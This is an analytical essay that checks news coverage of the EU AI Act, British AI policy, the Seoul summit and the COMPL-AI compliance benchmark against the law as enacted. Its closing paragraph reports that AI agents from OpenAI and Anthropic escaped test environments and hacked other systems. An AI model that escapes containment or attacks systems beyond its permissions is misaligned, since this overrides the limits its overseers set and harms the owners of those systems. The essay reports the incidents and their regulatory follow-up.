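The argument needed an answer, because the dismissal showed that OpenAI's internal governance was unstable but not whether an industry code would fail. Benifei's complaint about "voluntary agreements" also did not quite fit a proposal that its supporters called mandatory. Van Huffelen's comment was more revealing than the reporters made it seem, because she belonged to a government in the Council and was publicly disagreeing with three of the largest.

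They also wrote that the three-country agreement was "expected to accelerate negotiations", but it slowed them. Agence Europe reported no progress on foundation models at a meeting on 27 November, where Spain would not go beyond codes of conduct. By 2 December Reuters was calling these models the main hurdle, citing six unnamed sources.

Benifei's quotation also became outdated quickly. He described Altman as "now joining Microsoft", but Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within days. Fortune republished the text with Benifei's remark about visionary leaders in the headline and credited only Reuters.

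### The December deal

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement late on Friday 8 December, after one session of almost 24 hours and another of nearly 15. In *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) quoted Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, who called it "a historical day", and two critics. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the business group DigitalEurope complained about a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models". Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a privacy group, objected that the law would legalise live facial recognition in public.

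The reporters should have corrected Bonefeld-Dahl's description of the foundation model rules as "last-minute". The Parliament had adopted rules for these models in June, and Coulter and Mukherjee had themselves described the drafting in April.

The deal kept the tiers for general-purpose models. Every developer would have to prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Makers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. They could rely on codes of practice to show that they complied. The enacted law keeps this structure, but Foo and colleagues listed energy reporting as a duty for systemic-risk models, whereas the final Act includes energy consumption in the documentation for general-purpose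 models more widely.

Their account of biometric surveillance needs more qualification. They wrote that governments could use real-time systems in public only to search for victims of certain crimes, to prevent threats such as terrorist attacks, or to find suspects in the most serious crimes. The enacted law has similar exceptions for police, but a country must first pass its own law permitting such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each case in advance. So Jakubowska was right that the Act leaves room for live facial recognition, although it does not by itself authorise any police force to use it.

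The Reuters story reported fines ranging from €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explained that the top tier was for using banned AI, a middle tier of €15 million or 3% was for breaking the Act's other obligations, and the lowest was for supplying incorrect information. The final law cut the lowest percentage to 1%. It also caps fines on makers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, for breaches of their duties as model makers. A reader of the Reuters story could easily have assumed that OpenAI risked a fine of 7% of turnover for failing to document a model.

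### The explainer

On 14 December, Mukherjee, Coulter and Foo (2023) followed up with *Explainer-What's next for the EU AI Act?*, which quotes nobody by name. It reports that the only public disclosure from the talks was a press release, and that officials had scheduled 11 technical meetings to settle details.

Its timetable was better than the one in the deal story, in which the law was to enter into force "early next year" and apply two years later. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the bans would apply after six months and the duties on foundation models after 12. The enacted law used the same intervals, though it did not enter into force until August 2024. They were less careful in giving "predictive policing" as an example of a banned system. The final law bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits,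 so many police forecasting tools remain legal.

They also wrote that France, Germany and Italy had proposed "exemptions for European AI startups" in October and had "backed down" in December. The first claim poorly describes the plan, which was to replace binding rules with a code for foundation models in general. The second is only half true, because the three governments accepted legal duties but got a code of practice and light requirements for most models.

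How strictly the deal regulated a model depended on a threshold that neither Reuters story mentioned. The deal presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or calculations. Hacker knew of only one model that clearly exceeded the threshold, GPT-4, and thought that Google's Gemini and one or two others might. He called the minimum standards for the rest "extremely toothless" and wanted a threshold ten times lower.

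According to the explainer, the deal could still collapse. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was sceptical, and France could try to assemble a blocking minority of at least four countries when the governments' ambassadors considered the text. But the ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024.

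## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul summit, British policy and the AI Act in practice

### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea held the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park. Leaders met online on the first day, and technology ministers met in Seoul on the second. In an analysis on 29 April, Coulter (2024) predicted that the summit would struggle to match Bletchley, because fewer important people were coming and the debate about AI had changed.

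Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Vera Jourova, the EU's main technology regulators, would not attend the Seoul summit. The Canadian and Dutch governments told Reuters they would not attend either. Brazil was still considering its invitation. Geoffrey Hinton had declined because an injury made it hard to fly, and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, was concentrating on the next summit in Paris. Google DeepMind would not confirm whether it was going.

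Some of this is weak evidence of fading interest. Hinton's injury had nothing to do with the summit, DeepMind had not refused, and Coulter acknowledged that the organisers had always billed Seoul as a "mini summit". Canada and the Netherlands also took part in some form, since both governments backed the ministers' statement and Canada is one of the ten countries named in the leaders' Seoul Declaration.

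Coulter wrote that attention had turned from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI development needs. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, made a milder claim. She told him the debate had "expanded to include" market concentration and environmental impacts, which doesn't mean that anybody had stopped worrying about existential risk. Jack Stilgoe, a technology policy professor at University College London, thought it "inevitable" that AI would fail to live up to the hype. That prediction is too vague to check, but Coulter's own premise, that hype was giving way to questions about AI's limitations, has held up poorly because models have since become far more capable.

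A British government spokesperson replied that Seoul would build on Bletchley and bring "further progress on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", but did not address the absences.

Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected it to be "difficult to move beyond what was agreed at Bletchley Park". She was largely right about governments, whose Seoul texts were again non-binding. But 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, as Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts. Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

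The Seoul commitments were an advance on Bletchley, where governments had only encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities. They also addressed severe risks, even though interest in those had supposedly faded. But they were still voluntary, and the companies set their own risk thresholds.

Coulter had left Reuters by the time of the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, so he did not write the agency's coverage of it. On the opening day he was promoting a Sifted scoop about the French AI company Mistral's pursuit of defence contracts.

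### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising new laws on AI. On 17 July King Charles read out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, which contained more than 35 bills. The first sentence of Coulter's *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* made clear that none of them was a specific AI law. The government said only that it would seek to establish suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models.

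Nathan Benaich, founding partner of the investment group Air Street Capital, told Coulter that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief". Benaich invests in AI companies, so he had an interest in light rules, and Coulter quoted no lab to confirm his claim. Gaia Marcus, by then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted a bill as soon as possible.

No government bill has followed. Krupa (2024) reported in *UK AI legislation could slip into 2025, minister suggests* that a minister, Margaret Jones, said in December 2024 that the next steps "may be not this side of Santa". The law firm HSF Kramer later reported a further delay of at least a year. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles before a dedicated British law.

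The delay has left the AI Safety Institute dependent on companies' goodwill. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute did this testing without statutory powers, and that officials expected legislation to make it easier to work with more companies. Coulter mentioned the institute in his July story, but no 2024 Reuters story of his about its work has been found. He therefore seems to have missed some practical progress. *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute), published just before Seoul, announced results from tests of public models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and ability to act autonomously.

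The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. That week, the government also declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, saying it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

Coulter also worked on two stories about scrutiny of Alphabet's partnership with the AI company Anthropic by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Alphabet had invested $500 million in Anthropic and promised another $1.5 billion, and Anthropic used Google's cloud services. *Google parent's partnership with AI startup Anthropic under UK scrutiny* (Shabong and Coulter, 2024) reported on 30 July that the CMA was asking for comments. *UK watchdog probes Alphabet's deal with Anthropic* (Coulter, Bedi and Koilparambil, 2024) reported the opening of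 the formal inquiry on 24 October. A similar story from April, *UK watchdog seeks views on Microsoft's and Amazon's AI partnerships* (Shabong, 2024), credits only Shabong.

Both Anthropic stories quote only spokespeople for the two companies, who gave nearly the same statements in October as in July. The stories report that the regulator had concerns but don't explain how the deal might harm a rival or a customer.

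The inquiry ended on 19 November, a month before its deadline. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law. The CMA considers a deal's effect on competition only after establishing that it counts as a merger, so it did not rule on whether the partnership was harmful.

### Training data and the code of practice

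Coulter's EU reporting in 2024 focused on how much companies would have to reveal about their training data. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", which leaves wide room for interpretation.

Coulter set out the disagreement on 13 June in *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*. Matthieu Riouf, who runs the image-editing company Photoroom, compared training data to a chef's secret recipe. Dragoş Tudorache wanted summaries detailed enough for Scarlett Johansson or Beyoncé to find out whether a company had used their work. A Commission official spoke of balancing trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders.

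Coulter wrote that organisations "deploying" these models would have to provide the summaries, but the duty falls on the companies that make them. A business that only uses ChatGPT does not have to describe its training data. He also mentioned Johansson's complaint about a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers, but that dispute was about imitation, and readers could learn little from it about OpenAI's training data.

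The companies largely won this argument. The Commission's July 2025 template does not require them to name the specific works they used, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. For some private datasets, a general description is enough, so an artist such as Beyoncé would probably learn very little about whether her work was used.

On 20 September, Coulter (2024) reported in *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* that nearly 1,000 organisations and people had applied to help draft the code of practice, including Google, Amazon and, according to an unnamed source, OpenAI. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned against a code that was "too narrow or too specific". Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation feared that big AI companies would weaken the transparency rules.

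This is thin support for "push to dilute", because applying to join a public drafting process is not dilution and Coulter did not report any particular clause that a company had tried to remove. Later events make the headline look more accurate. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Brando Benifei and other lawmakers objected to a draft that made some model tests voluntary. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so they are not neutral either.

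Ten days after the lobbying story, Coulter's *EU picks experts to steer AI compliance rules* reported that the EU had chosen a "handful" of experts to decide how strictly businesses would have to comply. There were 13, according to Kroet (2024), and they led four working groups. Coulter named three: the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former British government adviser Nitarshan Rajkumar, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. The experts had real influence over the wording, but "decide" overstates their role, since the result needed the Commission's approval.

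The copy on Teiss, a British cybersecurity site, also has the code taking effect "in 2024", although it dates the final drafting meeting to April 2025. According to both September stories, a company could face a legal challenge if it claimed to follow the law while ignoring the code. In fact, a company may reject the code and show that it complies with the law by other means. Meta refused to sign after the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

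### The compliance checker

On 16 October 2024 Reuters published an exclusive on software that scores AI models against the Act. The Swiss startup LatticeFlow had built the checker with researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Coulter (2024) reported in *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral averaged at least 0.75 out of 1, but that some did badly on discrimination and cybersecurity.

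In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six principles in the AI Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, and gathered the legal duties under each. They then translated those duties into properties of a language model and chose existing tests to measure them.

For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. The researchers called this "cyberattack resilience" and measured it with hand-written attack prompts and 14 scenarios in which a model must follow a set of rules. To test whether a model would disclose that it was an AI, they asked it 74 questions, some of them misleading, and counted how often it correctly denied being human. One fairness test checked whether a model's guess about a person's income depended on the person's sex.

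They converted each result to a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and took simple averages, because the Act does not rank its requirements. These are some of their 2024 scores:

| Model | Fairness | Cyberattack resilience | Average across requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
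| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Qwen1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Coulter reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average on LatticeFlow's leaderboard, 0.89. In the paper it has 0.79 and comes second. Small choices about which scores to include can easily produce a gap this large. For example, every model scored 0 on traceability because none had a built-in watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as AI-generated. Leaving out that zero would raise Claude's average in the paper from 0.79 to about 0.88. Every model also scored a perfect 1 on protecting users' privacy, because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. The researchers found no adequate test for explainability.

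A score of 0.8 does not mean that a model is 80% compliant. The Act sets no pass mark on this scale, and Guldimann and colleagues stated that their checker is "not an official auditing software". The checker also combines duties on high-risk systems with duties on general-purpose models, and many models face only some of these duties. Coulter's two examples of poor cybersecurity were Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers label the cybersecurity duties as applying to high-risk systems and to models with systemic risk. Both models are almost certainly too small to be presumed to pose systemic risk, so their low scores would matter legally mainly if somebody built them into a high-risk product.

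The biggest omission from Coulter's story is the researchers' conclusion that none of the 12 models they examined complied fully with the Act. The main reason was that developers disclosed too little about their training and data, a problem that an average score cannot show. Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, told Coulter that the results were positive overall. Coulter quoted no independent expert who might have pointed out the difference between that assessment and the researchers' conclusion.

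He also wrote that EU officials "supported" the tool. The Commission welcomed it as a "first step" but said it could not verify external tools. He repeated the misleading 7% figure for fines from the December 2023 story about the deal.

Chandler (2026), in *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows*, reported that newer leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral also did poorly in a study of compliance with the AI Act and EU data protection law. Like LatticeFlow's scores, these results are not rulings by a regulator or a court.

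### Founders ask for a pause

Sifted published *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, by Coulter and Maya Dharampal-Hornby, on 30 June 2025, about a month before the Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, had written an open letter after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. Nearly 30 industry leaders backed the letter, including Anton Osika of the coding startup Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings.

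Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, told Sifted that big companies could afford to comply but startups might not have the resources. That worry is reasonable for the Act's high-risk rules, which can apply to a small company's product. It is less convincing for the duties that were about to start, because those fell on makers of general-purpose models. Most of the named signatories, including Fredrik Hjelm, who runs the scooter company Voi, did not make such models.

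Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia feared that national authorities would enforce the rules differently. This too mainly affects the high-risk rules, because the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models.

Everyone quoted by name wanted the EU to pause or rethink the law, or worked for a company whose executive had signed. Coulter and Dharampal-Hornby asked the Commission for comment but quoted no reply, and they included no MEP, copyright holder or civil society group. This choice of sources suits a publication for founders and investors, but it makes opposition to the Act look more uniform than it was.

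The table lists the people whom Coulter and his co-authors quoted or paraphrased in these nine stories.

| Story | Named reporters | People and roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul summit, April 2024 | Coulter | Martha Bennett, analyst; Francine Bennett, research institute director; Stilgoe, professor; Linda Griffin, Mozilla policy lead; Hinton, AI scientist; government and EU spokespeople |
| Training data, June 2024 | Coulter, with additional reporting by Leigh Thomas | Riouf, AI executive; Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI firm Hugging Face; Tudorache, MEP; Bruno Le Maire, French finance minister; a Commission official |
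| Labour's plans, July 2024 | Coulter | Benaich, investor; Marcus, research institute director |
| Anthropic partnership, July 2024 | Shabong and Coulter | Anthropic and Google spokespeople |
| Lobbying, September 2024 | Coulter | De Champris, technology trade group; Gahntz, Mozilla Foundation; Maxime Ricard, startup trade group; Amazon; a Google spokesman; unnamed sources |
| Code experts, September 2024 | Coulter | Nobody |
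| Compliance checker, October 2024 | Coulter | Tsankov, LatticeFlow chief executive; a Commission spokesperson |
| Anthropic inquiry, October 2024 | Coulter and colleagues | Anthropic and Alphabet spokespeople |
| Call for a pause, June 2025 | Coulter and Dharampal-Hornby, for Sifted | Schildt and Elf, founders; Dom Hallas, startup lobby group; Kitty Mayo, head of an industry body; Voica, Synthesia policy head |

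### The Act at the end of 2026

The founders did not get their pause, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. But that November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. Governments and MEPs reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to delay and weaken parts of the Act, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Critics said Europe was giving in to big technology companies. The deal still needed formal approval from the governments and the Parliament.

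Enforcement has become stronger for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first big test of these powers. Both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers doubt the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research.
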